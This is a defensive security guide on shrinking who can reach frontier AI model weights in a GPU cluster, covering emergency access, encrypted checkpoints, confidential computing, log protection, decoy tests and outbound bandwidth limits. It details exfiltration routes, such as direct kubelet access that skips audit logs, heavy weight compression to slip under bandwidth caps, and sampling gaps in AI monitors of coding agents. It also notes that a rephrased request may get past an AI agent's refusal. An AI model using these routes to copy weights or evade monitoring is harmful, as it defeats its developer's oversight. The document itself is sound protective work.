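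Czapiński and Wolafka plan for several kinds of failure. If the approval service is down, the engineer can call the team that runs it, or give a reason and make the change alone, which should alert the security team. If the safe proxy is down, the engineer can temporarily join the group that has direct access.

When the approval service is down, the emergency route to nodes that hold model weights should still need two people. Each could hold half of a sealed credential, kept somewhere that doesn't depend on the cluster. Letting one engineer proceed alone is reasonable for restarting a web service, but too weak for model weights, because an attacker could disable the approval service on purpose to use the easier route.

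The operator can also reduce what the credential exposes. Most emergencies require staff to restart machines or restore the control plane, and neither requires the weights. When someone uses the credential, the storage and key servers can refuse all requests from the affected nodes until the emergency is over. This keeps the model offline a little longer on those nodes, but it prevents new copies of the weights from reaching them. Weights already in memory remain exposed, so staff should shut down or wipe those nodes first if they can.

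Apple argues that even well-designed emergency access is too dangerous because it is exceptionally hard to limit while someone is using it. An administrator who backs up a server during an outage might accidentally copy private data, and ransomware groups look for credentials that grant such access. Apple's nodes therefore have no emergency route to users' data, even during a severe outage. Apple (2026) has also published an auditor's report, covering the year to April 2026, on the controls over the system that sets up these servers.

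Apple designed this to protect users' data, but the approach would also suit an AI developer's serving nodes, because they are interchangeable. If one behaves oddly, the operator can wipe it and start another. The design may no longer depend on Apple's hardware. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27*, a company blog post, reports that Apple is extending it to Google's cloud and NVIDIA GPUs. Training nodes are harder to run without any emergency access, because their software changes constantly and new faults are common.

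People will be tempted to use break-glass access for convenience. Anthropic's 2025 plans included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", which suggests that these accumulate easily. Google's engineers recommend tracking how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. In the example cluster, more than one use a month would probably mean that an ordinary tool is missing or the approval process is too slow.

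Someone outside the on-call team should review each use of the emergency credential by the next working day. After each use, the organization should also replace the credential, reinstall every node it was used on, and assign someone to make the same emergency less likely.

### Nights, weekends and drills

Lablup recorded manual recoveries that took up to 53 hours and attributed the longest delays to failures at night and on weekends. A rule that requires two people could lengthen these delays, because both have to be awake. The simplest solution is to leave most repairs until morning, provided a spare node has taken over and other spares remain.

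The on-call system should wake people when the main job has stopped, when spare nodes are nearly gone, or when there are signs of an attack. If the repair might need root, the system should call the engineer and the second approver at the same time. If the approver doesn't answer within ten minutes, the request should go to the next person on the list. Nobody should approve their own request, and open root sessions should end at every shift change so that the next team doesn't inherit them.

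Czapiński and Wolafka assume that a healthy rotation has 14 people at two sites, with two on call at a time. If the sites are in distant time zones, each can cover the other's night. The example cluster has slightly fewer administrators, 12, but a second approver doesn't need root. Any of the 28 technicians who repair training nodes could approve requests if trained to do so. This wouldn't put them in the highest tier, because an approver can't get in alone.

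A small developer may not have enough people for this. If a job on 64 GPUs, at $3 an hour each, waits eight hours for a second person, the delay costs about $1,500. That is probably cheaper than paying for a night shift, and much safer than giving one tired engineer root on every node.

Staff need practice with all of these procedures, especially the ones they hope never to use. Google has a training exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, which Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* mentions among the practices it developed as its systems grew. In exercises of this kind, an engineer works through a simulated outage while colleagues watch. For a GPU cluster, the organization could hold a drill every three months, with at least one a year at night:

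- **A failed node.** Someone injects a GPU fault, and the team restores the job without logging in to any machine.
- **A fault that the tools can't explain.** An engineer requests temporary root, and the team checks that the session ends on time and the node is reinstalled afterwards.
- **A missing approval service.** Staff turn it off and use the emergency route on a test cluster with an open-weight model.
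- **A suspicious request.** An approver receives a plausible request from a colleague whose account has supposedly been stolen, and has to confirm it through another channel.

In each drill, the team should record how long the work took and where people had to improvise. If the team couldn't restore a node without root, the organization should fix the tools before it removes anyone's standing access.

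## Keeping weights unreadable to the node's administrator

Even after an organization removes standing root access, people will sometimes have root on a node that holds weights. An engineer may get it for an hour to trace a fault, or an attacker may get it through a container escape. A developer can limit what they can read there by giving each job access only to the checkpoint it needs, encrypting the checkpoints and releasing keys job by job, and running the model in memory that the hardware protects from the host's administrator. Each measure is stronger and harder to set up than the one before, and only the third protects a running model from root on a serving node.

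### One checkpoint for one job

The storage system should admit a node only while that node runs a job that needs the files. When the orchestrator places a job, a small credential service can look up which checkpoint the job needs and issue a token for it. The token should name that checkpoint, permit only reading or only writing, work only from the network address of the node running the job, and expire soon. When the job ends, the storage server should reject the token and close the connection.

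In the example cluster, each training node writes about 100 GB of the 13 TB checkpoint, so its usual token can let it add new files but not read or overwrite old ones. After a failure, the replacement node gets a token that lets it read the failed node's share for perhaps 30 minutes. If the job restarts on a different number of nodes, the shares no longer match. A separate program on a well-protected machine can then redivide the checkpoint so that no training node has to read all of it.

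A serving node has to read the whole model from storage, but only while loading it, which takes three to eight minutes. If the node's storage token expires after 15 minutes, an attacker who gets onto the node an hour later can't use it to reach storage. They can still copy the running model, but not the unreleased models and hundreds of old checkpoints in the same store.

These credentials are only as reliable as the orchestrator's record of what is running. A cluster-admin or Slurm Administrator may be able to start a job that the credential service accepts as the real one. Root on a node that holds the token can also use it while it is valid.

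### Encrypted checkpoints and a key for each job

Ordinary disk encryption doesn't hide weights from root on a running node, because the kernel holds the disk's key and decrypts files for root as well as for the serving program. The training program therefore has to encrypt checkpoint files before they leave its memory. It uses a new random key for each file and has a key service encrypt that key with a master key that never leaves the service. The encrypted file key can then be stored next to the file. A job that needs the file sends the encrypted key to the service, which checks the job's identity and returns the decrypted key.

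If each of the 128 training nodes encrypts its share of the weights with a different key, root on one node can decrypt only 0.8 percent of the model, even if a storage mistake lets it download every share. Storage administrators and backup software can no longer read the weights. In the example cluster, suppliers' staff who control only the storage could come off the list of people who can reach the model.

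Decryption takes little time. Asad and Grunseid found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) that one processor core can handle about 13.9 GB per second. At that speed, one core would need about two and a half minutes for the 2 TB model, and eight cores would need less than 20 seconds.

The security team can also monitor key requests and investigate any that don't follow a job start. Deleting an old checkpoint's key makes every copy of it unreadable, including forgotten backups. Accidentally deleting the current model's key would make that model unreadable too, so the developer needs a backup of the master key and has to trust the people who hold it.

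Root on a serving node can still get around these protections by reading the key from memory, or by copying the job's credentials and using them to request the key. To prevent both, the key service needs proof of which software will receive the key, and that software needs memory that root can't read.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing provides both through a *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host never receives. AMD offers this as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX. Root on the host can stop the virtual machine, but a snapshot of its memory contains only encrypted data. The protection can extend to NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs.

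Loading a model then goes roughly as follows:

1. The host starts the confidential virtual machine, and the processor encrypts its memory.
2. Before the operating system starts, the processor computes a *measurement*, a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changed software produces a different fingerprint.
3. The GPU joins in protected mode. It checks the signatures on its own firmware and agrees on encryption keys with the driver inside the virtual machine. Software there checks the GPU's signed report against NVIDIA's list of expected values before using it.
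4. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends the key service an *attestation report*, signed by the hardware, that contains the measurement and a fingerprint of the public key.
5. The key service checks the signature, the measurement and the firmware version. It also checks that the report answers a random number it has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report.
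6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key with the machine's public key. Only the private key, which stays inside the machine, can unlock it.
7. The virtual machine downloads the encrypted weights from ordinary storage, decrypts them in protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

The GPU has to join before the key service releases the key. Otherwise, the virtual machine could load the weights onto an unprotected GPU.

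Disk encryption becomes useful again in this arrangement because the kernel that holds the disk's key runs inside the virtual machine, where the host's root account cannot access it.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined protected mode on an H100 GPU in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Normally, an administrator on the host can read the GPU's memory and control registers through its connection to the server. Protected mode turns on a firewall that blocks access to the memory. To test how well the firewall hides the registers, the researchers read all roughly 4.2 million positions where registers could be. With protection off, 7.94 percent returned a nonzero value, compared with only 1,042 positions (0.02 percent) with it on. NVIDIA hasn't published what most registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether the ones still visible are harmless.

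### C8s and the untrusted administrator

C8s applies this sequence to Kubernetes. Asad and colleagues treat the control plane, the storage and even the organization's own operators as untrusted. Kubernetes still schedules pods, but it doesn't control which of them receive keys. Before releasing a key, a certificate service checks the attestation report, the container image's fingerprint and a rule for that key. The service itself runs in a confidential virtual machine. According to the paper, an attacker who takes over the control plane can stop the model from running but can't read it.

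By default, the certificate service handles only keys that it can't decrypt. The model's owner runs a separate service that holds the real keys, independently checks each attestation report and encrypts the key for the pod. For owners whose key system can't do this, C8s has a fallback in which the certificate service briefly holds the unencrypted key in its own memory. An attacker who controlled the certificate service at that moment could take the key, so a developer with valuable weights should avoid the fallback.

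Certificates last for hours, and a pod has to pass attestation again to renew one. If the certificate service fails, running pods continue until their certificates expire, but new pods can't start. On a cluster that regularly replaces failed nodes, this would soon cause an outage, so C8s runs two copies of the service.

Kubernetes administrators may still be able to read the weights. C8s checks a container's image to decide whether it may start, but the same image can run with a different command or with other directories mounted. A cluster-admin might be able to start the approved serving image with a command that copies the weights, or open a shell in a running container. Asad and colleagues don't list either attack among those the design blocks. An operator should make the protected software refuse shells and unapproved settings, and remove from the image every tool the model doesn't need.

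The paper describes a design but reports no attempts to break it, and its authors' company sells the product. One alternative, the open-source Confidential Containers project, also protects individual pods. Another, Edgeless Systems' Constellation, puts a whole cluster, including its control plane, into confidential virtual machines.

### Protection per pod or per node

C8s can put either a single pod or a whole node into a confidential virtual machine. The choice determines whether the node's administrator is outside or inside the protected area.

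| | Per node | Per pod |
|---|---|---|
| What the hardware protects | The node's operating system, the kubelet, the agents and all pods together | One pod with its own small operating system |
| Can root on the node read the weights? | Yes | No |
| Who checks container images | The node, against a signed list | The pod itself, against a built-in list or signing key |
| GPUs | Several pods can share one | Each GPU or hardware partition belongs to one pod |
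| Startup | Seconds | Longer, by tens of seconds if a cloud provider supplies the machine |
| Extra memory | Little | A few hundred megabytes per pod |

Per-node protection keeps out the people who run the physical host, such as a cloud provider's staff. It does little against the developer's own administrators if they can log in to the node as root, because they are then inside the virtual machine that holds the weights. Asad and colleagues recommend per-node protection for large single-customer pools where pods share GPUs.

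Each serving pod in the example cluster uses all eight GPUs of a node, so sharing has no benefit and per-pod protection is a better fit. An engineer could then have root on the node to trace a network fault while the model runs, without being able to read the weights.

### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the same company, ran the same workloads with and without protection. They used one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and Intel's TDX, kept the same disks, and changed only the protection settings.

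| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, standard software | 34 to 39% less throughput |
| Serving on one GPU, patched software | About 1% less |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, tuned, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% less |
| The same, answers of 256 tokens | 14% less |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | Each step takes 11 to 13% longer |
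| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | Each step takes 24% longer |

The GPU calculates as fast as before, but sending it commands and moving data take longer. Each command now crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, vLLM sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, and the delays together lengthened a 4.5-millisecond step by 2.3 milliseconds. CUDA graphs can reduce this delay by recording a series of commands and submitting them as one. In an artificial test that recorded the entire step, they reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

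The 34 to 39 percent loss has a different cause. The serving program SGLang normally copies each new token back to the host while the GPU works on the next one, but in protected mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread removed nearly all of the loss. Serving programs did not yet include this change by default, so an operator should check for it before judging the hardware.

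With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them also takes time. Software can't eliminate this delay, but an operator can reduce it by dividing the model so that the GPUs exchange less data. With encryption on, the test model lost only 1.5 percent of its throughput on four GPUs and still delivered 94 percent of its eight-GPU throughput. The example cluster can't run its model on four GPUs because the model fills all eight.

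At $3 per GPU-hour, a 3 percent loss costs about $6,300 a year per serving node, and a 39 percent loss about $82,000. Only the higher figure would be a serious objection to confidential computing. Loading would also take longer. Asad and Grunseid report between 3.5 and 10 GB per second for encrypted copies to each GPU, so copying the 2 TB model would take 25 to 70 seconds, which is still less than fetching it over the network takes. They didn't measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes.

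Older GPUs may behave differently. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss of throughput on an H100, but the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than it did without protection. Operators should test at full load before deciding how many GPUs to buy.

### Training across many nodes

The training figures come from a single server, and the overhead across many nodes could be much higher. Training clusters normally let network cards read GPU memory directly. Protected mode blocks this on the B200 system, so data has to pass through the host's memory and an encrypted channel on both sides. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect.

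An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found that protected training steps on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. After each step, the GPUs combine their results by passing pieces around a ring, and each transfer must be encrypted and checked for tampering. Sending fewer, larger pieces cut the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to a factor of three. The B200 results are far better, so these slowdown figures are out of date, but the number of transfers still grows with the number of GPUs.

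Newer hardware should help. The TDISP standard would let GPUs and network cards connect directly to a confidential virtual machine, but the B200 system doesn't support it yet. Jain and colleagues say the largest protected group so far is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. The example cluster's 1,024 training GPUs would need 15 such racks, and NVIDIA's protection doesn't cover traffic between them.

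For now, confidential computing makes sense on the serving nodes, where root would otherwise get the whole model. Training nodes can rely on narrow tokens and separate keys, which limit root to a small share of the model.

### What remains exposed

Confidential computing does not protect against root *inside* the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over this machine also defeats the GPU's protection, because the machine holds the GPU's keys. A bug in the serving program could give an outsider the same access. The approved image should therefore have no login service, no shell and no account that an administrator can use.

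The weights also remain unencrypted in GPU memory, because the GPU has to calculate with them. Only access controls keep other software out. To read the weights directly, a thief would have to open the chip package and probe it, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

Some information leaks through *side channels*, such as the timing of operations. Gu and colleagues found that the host could see which kinds of management commands the driver sent to the GPU, though not their contents, and could estimate the size of some memory transfers. The host might also be able to repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing unprotected data. None of this revealed weights, and the researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

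Physical attacks are the most worrying gap for a cluster with many repairs. TEE.Fail, an attack researchers demonstrated in 2025, can break this kind of protection with a device placed between the processor and its memory modules. Battering RAM and BadRAM also exploit physical access to memory. C8s doesn't defend against any of the three because it assumes that whoever installs and cables the machine is honest. In the example cluster, that means trusting every technician who opens a server, including suppliers' staff. Wiping a node before a repair doesn't help if the technician leaves an attack device inside and the node later receives weights. An operator can have a second person inspect each server before it is closed, then seal the case.

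In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Such a module would address the physical attacks, but somebody still has to design and build it.

Engineers also lose detailed profiling and precise timing, which NVIDIA turns off on protected GPUs because both could reveal what is in memory. They can still measure overall throughput and activity on the processor. GPUs also have a debug mode that restores some of the timing data, but the key service should not release real keys to a GPU in that mode. Engineers can use debug mode on a test machine with an open-weight model. Any diagnostic tool they need on the real system has to be part of the approved image, so adding one during an outage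 means approving a new image first.

### Scrambling the layout of GPU memory

For GPUs with no protected mode, Jain and colleagues developed CloakLM, which makes stolen memory hard to interpret rather than hard to read. It loads the model's layers in random order, scatters their pages across GPU memory and can move them again while the model runs. It also fills the connection between host and GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data over it.

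The researchers tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. In about eight hours, they could reconstruct up to 11 GB of a model from a raw memory copy without CloakLM, but not even 64 MB with it. Copying 48 GB out took more than 8 minutes with CloakLM, up from 45 seconds. CloakLM didn't measurably slow the models' answers, but loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. That would add almost five minutes for the example cluster's model if its eight GPUs loaded in parallel.

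These results concern known attacks. The reconstruction attack tried different orders of the memory pieces until the model gave a correct answer. A better attacker might match pieces by the patterns in their numbers, which CloakLM leaves unchanged. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder and don't claim to make it impossible.

Someone with root on the serving node can defeat CloakLM by reading the host's map of where everything is, so using CloakLM shouldn't change who belongs in the highest tier.

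### AWS Nitro and the customer's own administrators

A cloud provider may tell a developer renting its GPUs that it can't read the weights. Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes this claim for Nitro, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines. AWS states that nobody, including its most privileged staff, can log in to a Nitro host, read a virtual machine's memory or access data on encrypted volumes. Staff do maintenance through a small set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

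The claim has support beyond a company's promise. The software that runs the virtual machines has no shell or remote login, and AWS has written the restrictions into its service terms. In late 2022, AWS hired the security company NCC Group to review the architecture and its security claims, and Redford (2023) announced the results in *Public Report*. Such a review is weaker evidence than an attempt to break into running servers.

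Nitro keeps out AWS's staff but not the developer's. An engineer with root in the developer's virtual machine can read everything in it, and a cluster-admin can still start pods on it. If the example cluster ran on AWS, the list might lose some of the 12 suppliers' staff, but it would still include all 40 administrators.

AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers to build a machine image that has no interactive access, includes only trusted software, keeps its storage read-only and accepts requests only through logged commands. AWS can attest to such an image, so a key service can release the weights' decryption key only to that image. Customers have to set this up themselves, because an ordinary AWS virtual machine lets its administrators log in as root.

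### Image signers and key administrators

With per-pod protection, tight settings and encrypted storage, root on a serving node no longer meets the test for the highest tier, but other people now do. Someone who can approve images without a second person's agreement could approve one that sends the weights to an outside address. The hardware would measure the image correctly, and the key service would release the key because the image is on the approved list.

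Someone who runs the key service could change its rules to release the key to their own machine, or export the key if the system allows it. Anyone who holds a backup of the master key can decrypt the weights if they get an encrypted copy, which many more people can reach. Administrators of the system that builds images may also be able to read the weights by changing an image before anyone signs it.

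On C8s, an operator also has to check the certificate service by hand when the cluster is first set up. Every later check depends on this one, so two people should do it together. The paper is less clear about who controls the list of approved images. In one passage, the operator signs the list and the certificate service signs the resulting file, but in another, only the build system holds the signing key. A developer should settle this before relying on the design, because whoever holds that key can decide what software receives the weights.

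C8s lets outsiders see the current list of approved images and the one before it. A dishonest signer could add a malicious image, use it, remove it, and then change the list once more so that neither visible version contains it. The developer should keep the list's full history on a system that the signers can't edit.

Suppose four people can sign images, three can change the key service's rules and two hold the backup key. If each can act alone, any of these nine people could obtain the weights. The developer can require two signatures for each image and two approvals for each rule change, and split the backup key so that neither holder can use it alone. Then none of the nine can obtain the weights without help, as long as no one person can switch off these requirements. The same person shouldn't sign images and approve rule changes, because one stolen account would then provide both a signature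 and an approval.

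## Testing whether the reduction worked

An organization can carry out every change on its plan and still leave a route to the weights open. An old certificate may still work, or an upgrade may have restored a removed permission. Anyone judging the work, such as an auditor or a board member, should ask what happened when someone tried to reach the weights using each new role.

### Permission tests with a decoy

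The tester should target a *decoy checkpoint*, files that look like a real checkpoint but contain random numbers or an open-weight model. The decoy needs the same storage, permissions and encryption as the real checkpoints, or the result won't apply to them. The operator can also put a worthless key in the key service and load an open-weight model on a spare serving node, so the tester can look for keys and for weights in memory.

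For each role in the access inventory, the operator creates a test account with the same groups and permissions as a typical member. An authorized tester from outside the team that designed the roles then has a day or two to try to reach the decoy. They try to read it directly, then follow the routes in the inventory, then look for other routes. The tester runs any attempt that could disrupt jobs, such as a container escape, on a test cluster with the same settings.

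| Test account | Expected result after the reduction |
|---|---|
| Daily operations role in Kubernetes | No decoy files, keys or shell |
| Slurm Operator | No decoy files, and no storage tokens in batch scripts |
| Monitoring agent's service account | Measurements only |
| On-call AI agent's credential | Alerts and job restarts only |
| Root on one training node | That node's share of the decoy |
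| Root on a wiped node | Nothing |
| Temporary root on a serving node | The whole decoy, unless the hardware keeps root out |
| Researcher authorized to copy the weights | The whole decoy |

The researcher's account is a control. If it can't read the decoy, the decoy is probably misconfigured, and the other accounts' failure to read it doesn't show that they lack access to the real weights.

The tester should use the AI agent's credential directly to try to copy the decoy, rather than asking the agent to do it. An agent that refuses one request might still agree to another with different wording.

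If the tester reaches the decoy with a role that the inventory lists as harmless, the inventory is wrong about that role, and probably about every other role with the same permission. A tester who fails with a role listed as dangerous may have run out of time, so the role should stay listed as dangerous until somebody can name the control that stopped them.

The tester should also try credentials that should no longer work, such as a former administrator's token, an old admin.conf file and the storage token of a finished job. They should then try a valid token from an outside address, which takes minutes and shows whether access is restricted by network location. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.

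Software can repeat the simplest checks. Anthropic runs automatic tests on some changes to its infrastructure code, for example to confirm that two nodes that shouldn't exchange traffic can't. A cluster operator could likewise have a program try to read the decoy with each low-privilege account every night. People would then need to repeat the full test only about every three months and after major upgrades.

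### What the logs record

Each attempt should leave a record somewhere. If the tester writes down the exact time of each action, the security team can compare those notes with its logs.

| Action | Where to look for a record | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a pod or role binding | Kubernetes audit log | Anything the audit policy leaves out |
| Opening a shell through the API server | Kubernetes audit log | What the person typed |
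| Sending a command directly to a kubelet | Network records and process records from the node | Any entry in the Kubernetes audit log |
| Reading etcd directly | Network records and logs from the etcd machine | Any entry in the Kubernetes audit log |
| Reading files or memory as root | The node's own audit log | Everything after root turns it off |
| Reading a checkpoint from shared storage | The storage server's log | Reads from the node's page cache |
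| Fetching a decryption key | The key service's log | What the holder does with the key |

The API server writes the Kubernetes audit log, and a policy file determines which requests it records and in how much detail. Without a policy file, the server records nothing. It applies the first rule that matches each request, so a broad rule near the top, perhaps added to save disk space, can exclude events that a later rule should record. An auditor should therefore read the policy as well as the log.

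Storage systems often don't log individual reads by default. Without those logs, the security team can't tell whether anyone has copied a checkpoint, so turning on read logging matters more than most of the Kubernetes settings.

Commands can reach a kubelet through the API server or directly. The audit log records requests sent through the API server, and Elastic's *Kubernetes API Server Proxying Request to Kubelet* provides a ready-made alert for them. The rule ignores requests for metrics and health checks, which monitoring programs make all the time. Direct requests bypass the audit log, so Elastic's *Potential Direct Kubelet Access via Process Arguments* checks the sending machine for programs started with a kubelet's address on their command line. That should catch someone typing a standard command, but a program that builds the address internally would probably escape it. Records from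 the network equipment are harder to evade, because they show every connection to port 10250, whichever program made it.

An older outside audit by NCC Group also found flaws in Kubernetes' own logging that could help an intruder who already controlled a cluster stay hidden.

### Keeping logs away from administrators

Because root can alter a node's logs, the node should send each entry to another system within seconds. That system should belong to a separate team, and it should let nodes add entries but never change or remove them. Cluster administrators shouldn't have accounts on it.

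Sending logs to a separate system protects the records made before an attacker took over the node. Afterwards, root can stthe logging program or feed it false entries. Every node should therefore send a signal at least once a minute, and the receiving system should raise an alarm when a node goes silent. Numbering the entries makes gaps visible. The tester can check this by turning off the logs on a test node and timing how long it takes someone to call.

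The logging program on the nodes usually runs as root, so anyone who can change it belongs in the inventory. It is safer for the logging team to control only the receiving system and for the usual two approvers to review changes on the nodes.

A setting that turns off a control shouldn't also turn off its log. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a setting that, for outside contractors, turned off both the filters against biological weapons requests and the record of what those filters would have flagged. The gap lasted eleven months. The same could happen on a cluster if an emergency option that skips the pod rules also skips the log entry.

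Checking only a sample of activity can also miss a theft. Anthropic's monitors of its internal AI use checked only 0.2 percent of some traffic, and all the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed last summer occurred in the traffic sampled at that rate. Sampling can work for behaviour that happens often, but a thief needs to read a checkpoint only once, and a 0.2 percent sample would miss that read 499 times out of 500.

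### Events that deserve an alert

Most events that could indicate theft also happen in ordinary operation, so an alert is useful only if the security team knows what normal activity looks like.

| Event | Normal cause | Raise an alert when |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged pod on a GPU node | Driver, storage or monitoring software | The image or namespace isn't on a short approved list |
| Process snapshot | Faster startup of a serving program | Nobody scheduled it, or the file goes to an unusual place |
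| New or changed role binding | A reviewed change in the repository | No approved change matches it |
| Bulk checkpoint read | A job starting or recovering | No job started, or the node read more than its share |
| Break in a node's logs | A planned reboot | Nobody planned one |

In the example cluster, a replacement training node that reads 300 GB instead of the usual 100 GB needs investigating, as does a serving node that reads the model when no serving program is starting. Nobody has a routine reason to read the decoy, so a single read outside the nightly checks justifies waking someone up.

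Many alert rules run on a schedule. Elastic's rule for requests through the API server runs every five minutes, and a node can read the whole model from storage in three to eight minutes, so a thief might have a full copy on the node before anyone sees the alert. Narrow storage tokens therefore have to prevent the read, while the alert gives the security team a chance to stop the copy from leaving.

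Simulated attacks show whether the alerts work. Wazuh, which makes security monitoring software, has published a demonstration that uses the free tool Stratus Red Team to simulate attacks on a Kubernetes cluster. Wazuh tuned the audit policy to record the events those particular attacks produce. An operator who copies the setup will catch the same attacks, but that is little evidence that it will catch others, so the tester shouldn't tell the logging team in advance which methods the test will use.

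A test also has to cover everything that happens after the alert. In February 2026, Anthropic described an AI monitor that flagged about 10,000 cases a week among its employees' coding agents. A second model removed common false alarms, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts. The monitor had caught 91 percent of 187 synthetic attacks, but Anthropic hadn't tested the second model the same way, so it was unknown how many of those attacks would have reached a person. A decoy test should count as a success only if somebody saw the alert and cut off the access.

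### Limits on outbound traffic

Even if every other control fails, a thief still has to get the weights out of the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that limiting outbound data is attractive because, if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

The minimum time to steal a model is its size divided by the speed of the line. At 1 gigabit per second, the example model's 16 trillion bits take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, to transfer.

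| Outbound limit | 2 TB, full size | 500 GB, half a byte per parameter | 125 GB, one bit per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |

The last column is based on experiments in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies need compressed models to run quickly, but a thief can accept a copy that needs repair. The researchers compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of its original training data. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6 percent.

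The evidence for large models is less direct. Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals. They suggest that even 0.1 bits per parameter may be possible, but they didn't show that such a copy would work. A defender should still plan with the last column of the table, because the first assumes the thief doesn't compress the weights.

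Brown and colleagues also calculate a thief's chance of success, assuming a constant daily risk of detection. If that risk is 10 percent, a thief who needs 18.5 days succeeds 14 percent of the time, and one who needs 28 hours succeeds 89 percent of the time. A limit of 10 megabits per second therefore gives good protection only if the security team usually notices a theft within hours.

The limit must apply to the whole site. Every serving node holds the same weights, so a thief with access to 100 nodes could send a different part from each. If each node may send 10 megabits per second, 100 nodes together can send 1 gigabit per second.

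How low the limit can go depends on what users need. If a serving node produces 5,000 tokens a second at about 4 bytes each, its text needs only 0.16 megabits per second, though message formatting adds to that. Images, audio and video need far more. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text compresses much better than weights do, so compressing the answers lets a developer set a lower limit without slowing its users.

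A thief could also hide pieces of the weights in answers sent to accounts they control. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's answers for this. It also recommends quotas, fixed message formats and a rule that serving machines may send messages only in answer to requests.

### Anthropic's limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary" limits on traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights. It expected to get transfer rates low enough that even an attacker who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to steal a model before anyone noticed. The work had already been useful because engineers first had to find out what data was leaving and why.

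Anthropic has since reported little about its progress. In February 2026, it wrote that the limits made theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect, a more modest claim than the one it hoped to make eventually. The August report still lists the limits among ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and didn't identify which six. None of these descriptions gives a rate, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

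Anthropic had also said in 2025 that it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that this would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had run workloads in prototype isolated environments to see how much they slowed its staff, and it planned to serve models in isolated environments soon.

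An auditor with confidential access should ask for the rate, the highest daily total in the past year, the size of the smallest usable copy of the model and the names of everyone who can raise the limit.

### Who can change the limit

If the outbound limit is a setting in Kubernetes or on the node, someone with cluster-admin or root can remove it and steal the weights over a gigabit line in 4.4 hours instead of 18.5 days. The limit should be set on separate network equipment, run by people with no cluster roles, and raising it should require two approvals and trigger an alarm.

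*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, goes further by calling for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. Larger transfers would have to use encrypted drives. The draft assumes that the model is much larger than the data that legitimately leaves, and calls for other controls where it isn't. Developers can reduce the outgoing data by removing a model's hidden reasoning from its answers before sending them.

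Data can often leave by other routes, such as a management network, a supplier's remote support connection or nightly backups to another site. In a cloud, someone may be able to copy files straight from the developer's storage to another customer's without using the limited line. Thiergart and colleagues also require regular exfiltration tests. A tester could try to send 50 GB of random data through each route and record how much got out before somebody stopped it. Random data doesn't compress, so compression along the way won't inflate the result.

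Outbound limits don't prevent misuse inside the cluster. An intruder can run the model on idle GPUs and send out only the answers. A limit of 10 megabits per second would still let out about 108 GB of text a day. The intruder could also alter the weights, delete them, or copy them to a research cluster behind the same limit, where hundreds more people might be able to read them. Preventing such misuse requires the access controls and alerts, and a second limit on traffic between the clusters.

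### Four measures

The organization should report a few numbers every month, with targets that it set in advance. These would suit the example cluster:

| Measure | Target | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Identities with standing effective access to the full weights | 38, down from 155 | The count leaves out software or suppliers |
| Hours of root granted on nodes that hold weights | At most 10 a month | Several people share one session |
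| Break-glass uses outside drills | At most one a month | Staff use an unrecorded route |
| Time to detect a decoy read and cut off access | 5 minutes to alert, 30 minutes to cut off | The team knew about the test |

The four role changes left 56 identities. Removing standing root from the last 12 administrators reduces that to 44, and requiring two approvals for changes to the serving nodes reduces it to 38. Somebody outside the cluster team should recount from the live permissions, because a spreadsheet may only show what the team intended.

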